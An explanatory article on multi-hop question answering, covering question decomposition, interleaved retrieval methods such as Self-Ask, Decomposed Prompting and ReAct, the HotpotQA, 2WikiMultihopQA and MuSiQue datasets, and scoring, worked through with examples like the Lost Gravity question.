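# Question decomposition and interleaved retrieval in multi-hop question answering

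## Why some questions need more than one search

"In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" is a multi-hop question because answering it takes two facts from different documents. Lost Gravity is a roller coaster at Walibi Holland, an amusement park in the Netherlands. A search using the words of the question finds the encyclopedia article about the ride, which gives the name of the manufacturer, Mack Rides, but not its country. A system needs a second search, for Mack Rides, to find that the company is German and that the answer is therefore Germany.

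*Retrieval–Reasoning Processes for Multi-hop Question Answering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ordinary factual questions, which a single passage can often answer, from multi-hop questions, which require a system to combine evidence, compare entities or follow relations across several documents. Multi-hop question answering is the study of systems that can do this. The dominant approach now is to give a large language model a search tool. The model splits the question into simpler ones, searches between reasoning steps, or does both.

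A single search has trouble here because the question names the ride but contains nothing that points to the company. The opening paragraph of the article on Mack Rides describes a German firm in Waldkirch that designs and builds amusement rides. It does not contain the words "Lost", "Gravity", "country" or "manufactured". In *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues (2022) use this question to show that, until the first step is worked out, the text needed for the second has little in common with the query, in words or even in meaning. Retrieving more results helps little, because many firms build amusement rides and nothing in the question distinguishes Mack Rides from the others. The article on the ride also makes a wrong answer tempting, because the country it names is the Netherlands.

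### The basic vocabulary

A *hop* is one step of a multi-hop question and needs one fact, usually found in one passage. The Lost Gravity question has two hops. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) defines hops as the texts a reader has to consult, so the number of hops can differ from the number of inferences. A strict reader of the Lost Gravity question also has to infer "manufactured in Germany" from "German company", but doesn't need a third document.

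Mack Rides is the *bridge entity*, the person, place or thing that answers one hop and is needed to ask the next. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) explain the term in *HotpotQA* with a question about the birthday of Radiohead's singer and songwriter. A reader can look up the birthday only after finding out that the singer is Thom Yorke.

A *sub-question* is a simpler question split off from the original, and the system's answer to it is a *sub-answer*. Here the sub-questions are "Who manufactured Lost Gravity?" and "What country is Mack Rides from?" Until the first search identifies Mack Rides, the second sub-question has to be written as "What country is #1 from?", where #1 stands for the answer to sub-question 1. *Decomposition* means splitting a question into sub-questions and recording which of them depend on which answers. A model can get every sub-answer right and still get the whole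 question wrong, and researchers call the share of questions where this happens the *compositionality gap*.

A *chain of thought* is a series of reasoning steps that a language model writes out before its answer. For the Lost Gravity question, the model might write that Mack Rides is the manufacturer and that Mack Rides is German, then answer "Germany". The simplest way to get a model to write such a chain is *few-shot prompting*, which means placing a few worked examples in its input, with no further training. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that eight worked examples with written-out reasoning were enough for a large Google model to reach the best accuracy then known on a standard set of school mathematics problems.

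The *retriever* is the component that takes a query and returns passages from a collection. One family of retrievers matches words. BM25, the usual choice, scores each passage by the query words it contains, giving more weight to words that are rare in the collection or recur in the passage, and corrects for the passage's length. The other family uses a trained network to turn the query and every passage into *dense vectors*, which are long lists of numbers, and returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. Dense retrievers can match "built" with "manufactured", which BM25 cannot. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) trained one that beat a strong BM25 system by 9 to 19 percentage points in how often the top 20 results included a useful passage. Dense vectors do not solve the Lost Gravity problem, though, because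 they help when the query and the passage say the same thing in different words, and the question about the ride contains nothing about Mack Rides.

In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a model answers a question with retrieved passages in its input. The simplest RAG system searches once, using the question as the query, and the model reads the results.

### Chains, comparisons and mixtures

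The Lost Gravity question is a *chain*, in which each hop after the first depends on the answer to the previous one. A longer chain, "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?", takes three hops: Giles died in Belfast, Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling.

A *comparison* question such as "Who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln?" also needs two facts, but neither depends on the other. The question already names both people, so a system can look up their birth dates in either order or at the same time. It can then compare the dates without another search.

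Some longer questions combine chains of facts with a comparison. To answer "Which movie has the director born first, La La Land or Tenet?", a system needs four facts, which are each film's director and each director's date of birth. The two directors are separate bridge entities. Other longer questions join separate chains without comparing them, such as when the people who captured Malakoff came to the region where Philipsburg lies. A system must trace Philipsburg to the island of Saint Martin and then to the Caribbean, and identify the French as the people who captured Malakoff, before it can ask when the French came to the Caribbean (in 1625).

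In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) give a general way to draw all these shapes as graphs. Each node is a single-hop question, and an arrow runs from one node to another when the second question needs the first one's answer. The arrows never form a loop. A chain is a line of nodes, a comparison is two nodes with no arrow between them, and the Malakoff question is two branches that meet. The graph also shows the order of searches, since a system can search for any node once it has the answers that node needs.

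Yang and colleagues sorted 100 of their own questions by hand and found 42 chains and 27 comparisons. Another 15 didn't fit neatly into either group. They asked for the one thing that satisfies several conditions, such as the former Pittsburgh Pirates player nicknamed "The Cobra". A system can search for the nickname and then check the team, or it can list the people who meet each condition and find who appears on both lists.

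### Three datasets

Most of the evidence about multi-hop methods comes from three collections of questions built on Wikipedia. Each collection marks the passages that support the correct answer, called *gold passages*. The collections differ considerably in how their questions were created.

The Lost Gravity question comes from HotpotQA. Yang and colleagues started from the hyperlinks in the first paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, because a link between two articles usually reflects a real relation between their subjects. The article on Lost Gravity, for example, links to the one on Mack Rides. They showed paid online workers the first paragraphs of two linked articles and asked for a question that needed both. For comparison questions, they used paragraphs about two items from one of 42 lists of similar things. The workers also marked the sentences they had relied on, but wrote no sub-questions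 or sub-answers. They wrote the questions freely, so the phrasing varies, and some questions do not need both paragraphs.

A program wrote the questions in 2WikiMultihopQA. In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, Ho, Duong Nguyen and colleagues (2020) filled templates with facts from Wikidata, a database that stores knowledge as triples of subject, relation and object. Two triples can be chained if they share an entity, called the bridge entity. For example, Summit Entertainment distributed *La La Land*, and Bernd Eichinger founded Summit Entertainment, so a question can ask who founded the film's distributor. The program kept such a question only if the first article mentioned the bridge entity and did not contain the answer. A small group of questions uses a logical rule to merge two relations into one, as when a mother's father becomes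 a maternal grandfather. "Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln?" looks like a single lookup, and *ConRAG* (2026) points out that such wording gives no hint of the bridge entity. Each question comes with its triples, which record the reasoning path. Because the questions come from templates, they follow a few predictable patterns, which Khot and colleagues suspect make the dataset easier for methods that decompose questions.

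Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue by combining single-hop questions from five existing datasets. They looked for pairs in which the answer to one question was a named entity in the other. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" has the answer Sam Nujoma, and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" mentions him, so the two combine into "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" Because models often find shortcuts around the intended steps, the team then masked the bridge entity in each second question and tested whether trained models could still answer it. They discarded the pairs where the models succeeded, which left only 26.5% of the second questions. Workers then wrote the combined questions in natural English. Because each MuSiQue question was built from simpler ones, it comes with its full decomposition, including the sub-answers. One version of the dataset also pairs each question with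 an unanswerable twin, made by removing the evidence for one hop.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 112,779 | 192,606 | 24,814 |
| Hops | 2 | 2 or 4 | 2 to 4 |
| Who wrote them | Online workers, from linked paragraphs | A program, from templates | Online workers, from chosen single-hop questions |
| Paragraphs supplied with each question | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Annotation | Supporting sentences | Supporting sentences and triples | Sub-questions, sub-answers and a gold paragraph for each hop |

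The supplied paragraphs affect how results should be read, because a model that receives them does not have to search. They include the gold passages and *distractors*, passages that resemble the question but do not help answer it. HotpotQA has a second setting in which the system must search the first paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million of them. The other two datasets have no such setting, so Khot and colleagues made one for each by pooling all its paragraphs, which gave 430,225 for 2WikiMultihopQA and 139,416 for MuSiQue. Searching a pool of that size is a far smaller task than searching the web. The datasets are also old enough that models may have seen the questions in training. Researchers still use them, however. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), for example, tests on MuSiQue's 2,417 development questions.

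### Scoring an answer

The two usual answer scores come from *SQuAD* (2016), an earlier dataset of single-passage questions. *Exact match* gives a point when the system's answer matches the reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". *F1* gives partial credit for shared words. In retrieval, *recall* is the share of gold passages that the retriever returned.

Suppose a system retrieves the articles on Lost Gravity, Walibi Holland and Mack Rides, and answers "Waldkirch, Germany". The reference answer is "Germany". Exact match is 0, because the strings differ. For F1, half of the words in the system's answer are in the reference (1/2), and all of the reference's words are in the answer (1). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

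$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1}{\tfrac{1}{2} + 1} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Recall is 1 because both gold passages are among the three retrieved. If the system had stopped at the article on the ride and answered "the Netherlands", recall would be 1/2 and both answer scores would be 0.

Exact match and F1 can both misjudge an answer. When the expected answer is "Germany", exact match rejects "Waldkirch, Germany", which is correct, while F1 gives it 2/3, the same score it would give "East Germany", which is wrong. On SQuAD, people scored 77.0% by exact match and 86.8% by F1, and most of their mismatches came from including or leaving out inessential words. A model can also score full marks on both measures when its retrieval recall is incomplete. If it has retrieved only the article on the ride, it may still guess "Germany" or remember it from training.

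### What a method has to supply

Yang and colleagues showed that the effectiveness of a single search depends on the type of question. They tested one trained model first with each question's two gold paragraphs and eight distractors, then with the top ten results of one word-matching search over Wikipedia. F1 fell from 59.1 to 30.4 on questions with a bridge entity, but only from 55.1 to 50.7 on comparisons. Their explanation is that a comparison usually names both things to look up, so one query can find both. The model and retriever date from 2018 and the absolute scores mean little now, but the gap comes from the questions themselves, and a better reading model still couldn't use a passage that the search didn't return.

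So a method for chains must use reasoning to work out what to search for next. For example, it can write the query "Mack Rides" only after that name has turned up in an earlier search.

A model also needs true facts to reason from. Khot and colleagues asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to name the father-in-law of Queen Hyojeong of Korea without any search. It wrote that her husband was King Gojong and that Gojong's father was Heungseon Daewongun. The second statement is true and the reasoning is sound, but her husband was King Heonjong, so GPT-3 named the wrong king's father. The risk of error grows with the number of hops. Trivedi and colleagues point out that if a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets all *k* steps right with probability at most *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. At 90% per step, that limit is 81% for two hops and about 66% for four.

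A single search was not enough to answer the question about the queen. With the search results in its input, GPT-3 wrongly settled on King Sejo. When the system searched again after each sentence of reasoning, the model correctly identified the queen's husband and then his father, Crown Prince Hyomyeong.

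## Breaking a question into sub-questions

A decomposition gives a system that searches more than once the sub-questions to search for and shows which searches must wait for others. Placeholders mark where a sub-question depends on an earlier answer. In "What country is #1 from?", for example, #1 stands for the answer to sub-question 1. The question's *dependency graph* has an arrow from sub-question *j* to sub-question *i* whenever #*j* appears in the text of *i*.

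### A chain and a comparison by hand

*Erase to Improve* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the question of who, in 1772, set up the first committee of correspondence in the capital of the state that is home to Wellesley College. One way to split it is to work from the innermost description outward. "The state that is home to Wellesley College" contains nothing unknown, so it becomes sub-question 1, and #1 replaces it in the question. The innermost description is now "the capital of #1", which becomes sub-question 2. The remaining question is who set up the first committee of correspondence in #2 in 1772.

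| | Sub-question | Waits for | Sub-answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In which state is Wellesley College? | Nothing | Massachusetts |
| 2 | What is the capital of #1? | 1 | Boston |
| 3 | Who established the first committee of correspondence in #2 in 1772? | 2 | Samuel Adams |

The year stays in sub-question 3 because it describes the committee, not the college or the city. Each sub-question after the first depends on the previous answer, so the system has to run the three searches in order.

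"Who lived longer, Muhammad Ali or Alan Turing?" splits into "How old was Muhammad Ali when he died?" (74) and "How old was Alan Turing when he died?" (41). Neither sub-question contains a placeholder for an earlier answer, so both searches can run at once. The last step, "Which is larger, #1 or #2?", depends on both answers but needs no search.

The number of search rounds therefore depends on the longest path through the graph, not the number of facts. For example, answering "Are the directors of *Jaws* and *Casino Royale* from the same country?" requires four facts but only two rounds, because a system can look up both directors together (Steven Spielberg and Martin Campbell), then both countries (the United States and New Zealand).

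### Splitting in one go

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to decompose a question implicitly, without writing out the sub-questions. Asked whether Muhammad Ali or Alan Turing lived longer, the model writes that Ali died at 74 and Turing at 41, and concludes that Ali lived longer. Because the model splits the question, answers the parts and combines the answers in a single pass, there is no separate sub-question to send to a search engine or calculator, and one set of worked examples has to demonstrate all three steps. Dua, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Successive Prompting for Decomposing Complex Questions*, point out that examples chosen for their similarity to the whole question may be poor guides to its individual steps.

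Least-to-most prompting makes the split explicit. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use two stages, both with few-shot prompts and no training:

1. **Decomposition.** The prompt contains worked examples of splitting, followed by the new question. The model writes the whole list of simpler questions.
2. **Solving.** The model answers the list in order. Each prompt contains worked examples of answering, then the sub-questions answered so far with their answers, then the next sub-question.

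The original question goes at the end of the list, so the model's last answer is the answer to that question. For Lost Gravity, the list might be "Which company manufactured Lost Gravity?", "Which country is that company from?" and then the original question. The model can resolve "that company" because its prompt includes the previous answer, but a system that sends only the sub-question to a retriever must first replace the phrase with the company's name.

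Zhou and colleagues tested whether least-to-most prompting works on problems longer than the examples in the prompt. They asked a GPT-3 model to join the last letters of the words in a list, after showing it examples with two and three words. With chain of thought, accuracy fell from 84.2% on four-word lists to 31.8% on twelve-word lists. With least-to-most, it fell only from 94.0% to 74.0%. The gap was wider on SCAN, a test of turning commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions. When the test sequences were longer than those in the training data, least-to-most scored 99.7% and chain of thought 16.2%.

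These tasks involve no search, and the splitting is nearly mechanical. The model split word lists into shorter lists without error. Most of its remaining mistakes came from joining the pieces, as when it added "w" to "dte" and still got "dte". The results are good evidence that an explicit list helps a model with long problems, but the tasks don't test whether it can write sub-questions that retrieve the right passages.

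### Writing the next sub-question after the last answer

Least-to-most fixes the list before the model has any answers. In successive prompting, the model writes one simple question, answers it, and only then writes the next. Dua and colleagues describe this as two alternating calls to a language model *L*. Leaving out the worked examples that accompany each call, step *k* is:

$$q_k \leftarrow L(x, q_1, a_1, \dots, q_{k-1}, a_{k-1}), \qquad a_k \leftarrow L(p, q_k)$$

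Here *p* is the passage, *x* is the passage together with the complex question, and *q* and *a* are the sub-questions and sub-answers. The call that writes a sub-question receives the full history, but the call that answers it receives only the passage and that sub-question. The sub-question must therefore include any other information needed to answer it.

One example question is who kicked the longest field goal in the first half of an American football game. The model first asks for all the field goals in the first half, and gets 12, 42 and 33 yards. It copies those figures into its next question to ask which is the largest. Then it asks who kicked the 42-yard field goal, and gets Matt Bryant. Finally, it writes "There are no more questions left to ask" and gives his name as the answer.

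Because the calls are separate, each can have its own worked examples. Dua and colleagues keep two indexes of examples. One holds partly finished decompositions, and they search it using the complex question and the step number. The other holds simple questions with answers, and they search it using the current sub-question. A step can then use an example from a complex question that is quite different overall but shares that step.

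They tested successive prompting on DROP, a dataset of questions that often require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a supplied passage. With GPT-J, an open model of 6 billion parameters, F1 was 24.9 when the examples gave only answers, 27.6 with chain of thought and 29.9 with successive prompting. It rose to 31.9 when a calculator did the arithmetic, which is possible only because the arithmetic is a separate question. The scores are low by later standards, and again no search took place.

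Self-Ask, which Ofir Press and colleagues introduced in 2022, alternates in the same way but keeps everything in one running text. Later researchers have rebuilt it many times. The worked examples for it in *KG-Infused RAG* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) include the Ali and Turing question, the one about the two film directors, and "When was the founder of craigslist born?" The craigslist example begins with a statement that follow-up questions are needed. It continues with the question of who founded craigslist, the intermediate answer (Craig Newmark), the question of when Craig Newmark was born, and the date (December 6, 1952), and it ends with the final answer. The model writes the name straight into the next question, so there is no #1.

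Because fixed labels mark each follow-up question and intermediate answer, a program can easily stop the model after a follow-up question, run a search and insert the result. *Stop-RAG* (2025) uses separate prompts for writing questions and answering them. Each new question must target exactly the missing fact and repeat nothing already covered, and each answer must be based only on the retrieved Wikipedia text.

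Four years on, Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, used a version of the method built with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini as a baseline. At each step, the model either writes another sub-question, for which BM25 returns three passages, or gives its final answer. Passages from earlier steps stay in the input. With a language model as the grader, the system answered 51.9% of questions correctly on MuSiQue, the harder dataset, and 78.8% on 2WikiMultihopQA.

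### Decomposed Prompting

Decomposed Prompting, or DecomP, treats a decomposition as a small computer program. In the design that Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposed Prompting*, set out, a language model called the *decomposer* writes the steps, and separate components called *handlers* carry them out. The finished program for a question is a series of triples:

$$P = \big((f_1, Q_1, A_1), (f_2, Q_2, A_2), \dots, (f_k, Q_k, A_k)\big)$$

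In each triple, *f* is the name of a function, *Q* is the sub-query for it and *A* is the answer that comes back. The last answer, *A<sub>k</sub>*, is the system's answer to the whole question. The decomposer learns the format from a few complete programs in its prompt. A *controller*, which is ordinary code, then runs this loop:

1. It gives the decomposer the question and all the steps so far.
2. The decomposer writes the next function name and sub-query.
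3. The controller fills in any placeholders and passes the sub-query to the handler for that function.
4. The handler returns an answer, which the controller adds to the program.
5. The loop repeats until the decomposer writes a special marker meaning "end of questions". The controller then returns the last answer.

A handler can be a language model with its own prompt, a trained model, a calculator or a search engine. It can also be another decomposer that splits its sub-query further, or the same decomposer working on a smaller version of the problem. For example, DecomP can reverse a long list by halving it repeatedly until the pieces are short enough for the model to reverse reliably.

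When a hop has several answers, the decomposer can use an operator called *foreach*, which runs a sub-query once for each item in an earlier answer. Khot and colleagues show it on a dataset of invented facts, with the question "What awards have movies produced by people born in 1910 won?" The first step finds two people. The next runs once for each person and finds three films in total, and the last runs once for each film and collects the awards. A system that kept only one answer per hop would miss most of the awards.

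Giving each step its own prompt helps even when the procedure stays the same. Khot and colleagues tested DecomP on a task of picking letters out of words and joining them. As a control, they wrote all of DecomP's steps into one long chain-of-thought prompt. DecomP was more accurate than this control, and its accuracy stayed close to 100% as the lists of words grew longer.

For multi-hop questions, retrieval is one of the handlers. The Lost Gravity question appears in the DecomP prompt as a worked example with three steps:

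1. The decomposer sends "Which company manufactured Lost Gravity?" to a retrieval handler. The handler searches, has a reading model answer from the results, and returns both the answer, Mack Rides, and the passages.
2. The decomposer sends "The company Mack Rides is from which country?" to the same handler, which returns Germany and more passages.
3. The decomposer sends the original question to a final reader, along with the passages from both searches. The reader answers "Germany", and the decomposer writes the end marker.

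The final answer comes from reading the passages again, not directly from the sub-answer in step 2. A wrong sub-answer therefore causes errors partly by leading to the wrong passages. If step 1 had returned the name of the park, step 2 would have fetched the wrong article, and the final reader would have had no information on Mack Rides' home country.

Khot and colleagues tested this program on 300 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, using OpenAI's Codex and three sizes of Google's Flan-T5. They compared it with the same models answering from memory, and with a single search that used the original question as the query. With Codex, DecomP had a higher F1 than the single search on 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, and about the same on HotpotQA. With Flan-T5-XXL, which has 11 billion parameters, DecomP had a higher F1 on all three. It beat answering from memory in every case.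 A GPT-3-sized model wrote the decompositions even in the Flan-T5 tests, because smaller models could not reliably produce the format. The Flan-T5 results therefore show only that a small model can answer sub-questions well.

*PRISM* (Nahid and Rafiei, 2025) lists F1 scores for DecomP and for a system with a single search: 53.5 and 50.7 on HotpotQA, 70.8 and 46.4 on 2WikiMultihopQA, and 30.9 and 20.4 on MuSiQue. The two systems' scores come from different papers, so the exact gaps mean little, but the differences between datasets are plausible, given HotpotQA's many comparison questions and 2WikiMultihopQA's predictable templates.

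These results all date from the first years of prompting. Current models need far less help with the format, but many search systems still divide the work among a planner, separate tools and a program that passes answers between them.

### What makes a good sub-question

A sub-question often has to serve as both a search query and an instruction to the model that reads the results, and the retriever and that model might not have the original question. A good sub-question therefore can be answered from a single passage, makes sense on its own, and keeps every constraint that the original question places on that hop.

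Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World*, built a benchmark around the first condition. They call a query *atomic* if it seeks one minimal piece of information, typically one attribute of one entity, and *compound* if it seeks several or asks for a comparison. Their 1,608 questions concern invented future events involving real people and companies, so a model cannot answer from memory. A language model replaces the search engine and is given the list of facts behind each question. It returns four results per query. At least one states the relevant fact if an atomic query matches it, while all four are loosely related noise if the query is compound.

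This makes the benchmark a strict test of question splitting, and about a quarter of its questions require 11 or more facts. But it penalizes non-atomic queries more than a real search engine would. A single web page may well compare two cars on price and range, for example, and a query for both could find it. The definition of an atomic query is still a good guide to writing sub-questions.

A split is too coarse when a hop that needs its own sub-question doesn't get one. An and colleagues trained a model to search, and some of its recorded attempts contain bad splits. In one, the model had to name the weekly publication in Jeanne Flanagan's birthplace that comes from the school attended by the author of *America-Lite*. It correctly identified the author as David Gelernter and the school as Yale, but it wrote no sub-question about Flanagan's birthplace, which is New Haven. It assumed Boston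 and searched for a weekly publication that Yale issues there. The search returned an article about a University of Connecticut newspaper. The model still answered "The Yale Herald", which is correct, so a score based only on the final answer would not show that the model had skipped a hop and assumed the wrong city.

A decomposition can be too fine. Another question mentions that the director of *The Mystic Masseur* was born in a city in the same country as Kattalai, then asks which state of India Kattalai is in. The question already names the country, so one search for Kattalai is enough. The model first looked up the director, Ismail Merchant, and his country of birth. Both sub-answers were right but unnecessary, and each extra step takes time and adds a chance of failure.

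Errors that drop or alter a condition in the question are harder to spot because each sub-question looks sensible. Asked who has legislative power in the city where Chopin grew up, the same model planned to find the city where he was *born*. Chopin was born in the village of Żelazowa Wola and grew up in Warsaw, so a correct answer to that sub-question leads to the wrong council. For another question, about the spouse of the person who won the popular vote in the 2000 US election, the model's plan began with finding the winner of the *electoral* vote. That was George W. Bush, so following the plan correctly would lead to Laura Bush instead of Tipper Gore.

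Even the football example has this weakness. Its last sub-question, "Who kicked the 42-yard field goal?", no longer mentions the first half. If another player had kicked a 42-yard goal in the second half, the model answering that sub-question could not have told which goal was meant.

Some sub-questions are **not self-contained**. In an example that Nahid and Rafiei use to illustrate their system, the first sub-question asks who lived with Van Gogh, and the second is "Who was that person married to?" The phrase "that person" gives a search engine little to search for, and missing names are common enough to need their own remedies. A name can also be ambiguous. Mo and colleagues converted some of MuSiQue's reference sub-questions from shorthand into ordinary English, and one became "Who is the performer of Green?", although several albums have that title. The DecomP prompt avoids this problem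 by including the word "company" in "The company Mack Rides is from which country?"

### How often the split is at fault

Nahid and Rafiei report that language models are remarkably good at splitting questions. In early experiments, they inspected 100 failures on HotpotQA and MuSiQue by hand and traced only 8% to decomposition, for example to sub-questions that were too fine. An and colleagues list decomposition errors as one of three critical failures in trained search agents, along with missing evidence and faulty reasoning, but give no figure for how often each occurs. The two papers count different things, and they do not flatly contradict each other, since a fault can be critical when it happens and still be uncommon.

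PRISM, the system that Nahid and Rafiei built, uses sub-questions to select passages rather than to search for them. The dataset supplies a set of passages with each question, including the gold passages. One language model selects the relevant ones, and another checks the rest for anything missed. Both models receive the original question and the full list of sub-questions. A sub-question that doesn't name its subject, such as "Who was that person married to?", does little harm because the right passage is already in the set and the model can identify the person. PRISM can often compensate for a badly split question, so few of its failures result from bad splits.

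In a search agent like the one An and colleagues trained, the sub-question determines which passages the model reads. They define a decomposition error as a sub-query that deviates from what the question needs. Such a sub-query can keep the agent from finding the evidence, so a badly worded sub-question could be harmless in PRISM but cause the search agent to fail.

Decomposition improves PRISM's recall, even though it causes few of the system's errors. When Nahid and Rafiei removed the component that splits the question, recall fell from 90.9% to 86.8% on HotpotQA and from 83.2% to 68.8% on MuSiQue. Splitting matters most on MuSiQue, which has the longest chains, and the model usually does it well enough that most of the remaining failures come from other steps.

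Studies also disagree because they label errors differently, and a study that has no category for decomposition errors can report none even when they occur. An and colleagues have no such category in their description of the errors that remain in their trained system, and they put "imprecise or poorly formulated queries" under retrieval. Mo and colleagues sort failed hops on MuSiQue into two groups, according to whether the gold passage was missing or was present but didn't yield the needed fact. If the model writes a bad sub-question and the search misses the gold passage, the hop counts as a retrieval failure.

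A failure can also have several causes. *π-CoT* (2025), which has a model translate the question into a program in the logic language Prolog, first attributed each failed example to the earliest error in a fixed order. A further check found later errors that this count had missed. Under any such rule, the share of failures attributed to decomposition depends partly on its place in the order.

*PRoH* (2025) describes a system that searches a graph of linked facts instead of text passages. Its error analysis attributes 33% of errors to planning and 43% to writing the final answer. The planning figure is much higher than PRISM's 8%, but it covers a broader category that includes setting subgoals as well as splitting the question. Planning also guides the search through the graph, which gives a bad plan more chance to cause errors.

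An and colleagues offer some indirect evidence of how much bad plans matter in a search agent. Their training method detects a faulty step, erases it and has the model try again, with separate repairs for the initial plan, later searches and sub-answers. With all three repairs, a 7-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 56.4 on HotpotQA. F1 fell to 54.5 without the plan repair, 53.3 without the search repair and 50.9 without the sub-answer repair. They note that the model can often recover from an imperfect plan once it starts reading search results. But the plan repair applies only to the first search, and the search repair handles badly worded sub-questions after that, so bad sub-questions probably hurt performance more than the 1.9-point drop without the plan repair suggests.

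The 8% is therefore a rough estimate for a capable model that already has the passages. With a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. The share is probably higher when the sub-questions are also used as search queries. Researchers could measure this more directly with MuSiQue, which includes reference sub-questions. They could run the same search system once with its own sub-questions and once with the reference ones, and count how many wrong answers become right.

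## Alternating reasoning with search actions

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), named for "reasoning" and "acting", had a model alternate free-form reasoning with search commands in one running text. If the model splits the question, it does so somewhere in that reasoning. In least-to-most prompting, Self-Ask and Decomposed Prompting, by contrast, the model writes each sub-question in a set place, such as a line in a list or the input to a handler. Many later search systems copy ReAct's design.

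### Thoughts as actions

ReAct treats the model as an *agent*, a system that repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation in return. Its *context* at step *t* is everything it has observed and done so far. It chooses each action from a set *A*, which for question answering contains three commands for using Wikipedia:

- **search[entity]** returns the first five sentences of the article with that title. If there is no such article, it returns five similar titles.
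- **lookup[string]** returns the next sentence in the article that contains the string, like the "find" function in a web browser.
- **finish[answer]** ends the task and submits the answer.

Yao and colleagues widen this set to include *L*, the space of all possible text:

$$\hat{A} = A \cup L$$

An action from *L* is a *thought*. It does nothing to Wikipedia and brings back no observation. Its only effect is to make the context longer:

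$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$$

Here *c<sub>t</sub>* is the context and *â<sub>t</sub>* is the thought. A search also adds its result to the context. The model chooses each action based on the context, so a thought can change the next search even though it changes nothing outside the model. As with Self-Ask, a program has to insert each real result, or the model would make up an observation.

A thought can be any text, so the model needs some guidance on what to write. Yao and colleagues picked six questions at random from HotpotQA's training set, wrote out solutions by hand, and put them in the prompt for PaLM-540B, a 540-billion-parameter Google model. They did not train the model, and adding more examples did not help.

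In one of the six examples, the question is the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building, extends into. The opening of the article on the orogeny doesn't mention an eastern sector, so the next thought is to look up that phrase, which identifies the area as the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" returns a page listing two regions, so the next thought is to search for "High Plains (United States)" instead. That article gives the answer, 1,800 to 7,000 feet. The example therefore teaches the model to recover from a poor search as well as to split a question.

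### The Lost Gravity question as a trace

The table below illustrates the same format with the Lost Gravity question. It is not a recorded run, and the observations are shortened. Italics mark the parts of the thoughts that decompose the question.

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *I need to search Lost Gravity, find its manufacturer, then find which country the manufacturer is from.* | search[Lost Gravity] | A steel roller coaster at Walibi Holland in the Netherlands, made by Mack Rides |
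| 2 | Mack Rides manufactured Lost Gravity. *I need to search Mack Rides and find its country.* | search[Mack Rides] | A German company in Waldkirch that builds amusement rides |
| 3 | Mack Rides is a German company, so the ride was manufactured in Germany. The answer is Germany. | finish[Germany] | None |

The first thought contains the whole decomposition, listing two sub-questions in order with "the manufacturer" in place of the placeholder #1. In the second thought, the model extracts the bridge entity from the observation and rewrites the second sub-question with that name filled in. In the third, it only combines the two facts.

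The model can depart from the plan in its first thought. If the opening of the first article had not named the manufacturer, the second thought could have been to look up the word "manufactured". Unlike the handlers in Decomposed Prompting, a ReAct model has the original question in its context when it reads each observation, so a vague sub-question does less harm. But the sub-questions are mixed into free text, which makes them harder to check one by one.

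### Results on HotpotQA

Yao and colleagues gave PaLM only the question, without supporting paragraphs. They built the comparison prompts by deleting parts of the same six solutions. Removing the thoughts left an acting-only prompt, removing the actions and observations left a chain of thought, and removing all three left plain questions and answers. They also tested a *vote*, in which the model writes 21 chains of thought with some randomness and the most common answer is chosen.

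The table gives exact match on HotpotQA and accuracy on FEVER, a dataset of claims that a system must label as supported, refuted or impossible to judge from Wikipedia.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Vote among 21 chains | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Acting only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Vote, falling back on ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |
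| ReAct, falling back on the vote | 35.1 | 62.0 |

These scores are now outdated, and they were low even in 2022, when the best system trained for HotpotQA reached 67.5. Its training data contained about 140,000 examples, according to a blog post on ReAct by Yao and Cao (2022).

On HotpotQA, ReAct beat acting alone by 1.7 points but scored 2 points below chain of thought, which did not search. Neither gap is large. Yao and colleagues also compared PaLM with GPT-3 using ReAct on a random 500 questions. GPT-3 scored 30.8 and PaLM scored 29.4, which is 2 points above PaLM's main result. A different sample of questions could plausibly have put ReAct level with chain of thought.

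One combined method starts with ReAct and switches to the vote if ReAct has not answered within seven steps. The other starts with the vote and switches to ReAct if the most common answer appears in fewer than half of the chains, which suggests that the model does not know the answer well. The combinations matched the performance of the 21-chain vote with only three to five chains.

The 35.1 score can also be used to estimate how often ReAct failed to finish. The first rule changes the outcome only when ReAct gives no answer, so the whole 7.7-point rise from 27.4 came from such questions. If the vote was right on a third of them, its usual rate, ReAct must have run out of steps on almost a quarter of all questions, or more if those questions were harder than average. More steps would probably not have helped much, since only 0.84% of the runs that ended in a correct answer had used all seven.

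### What went wrong

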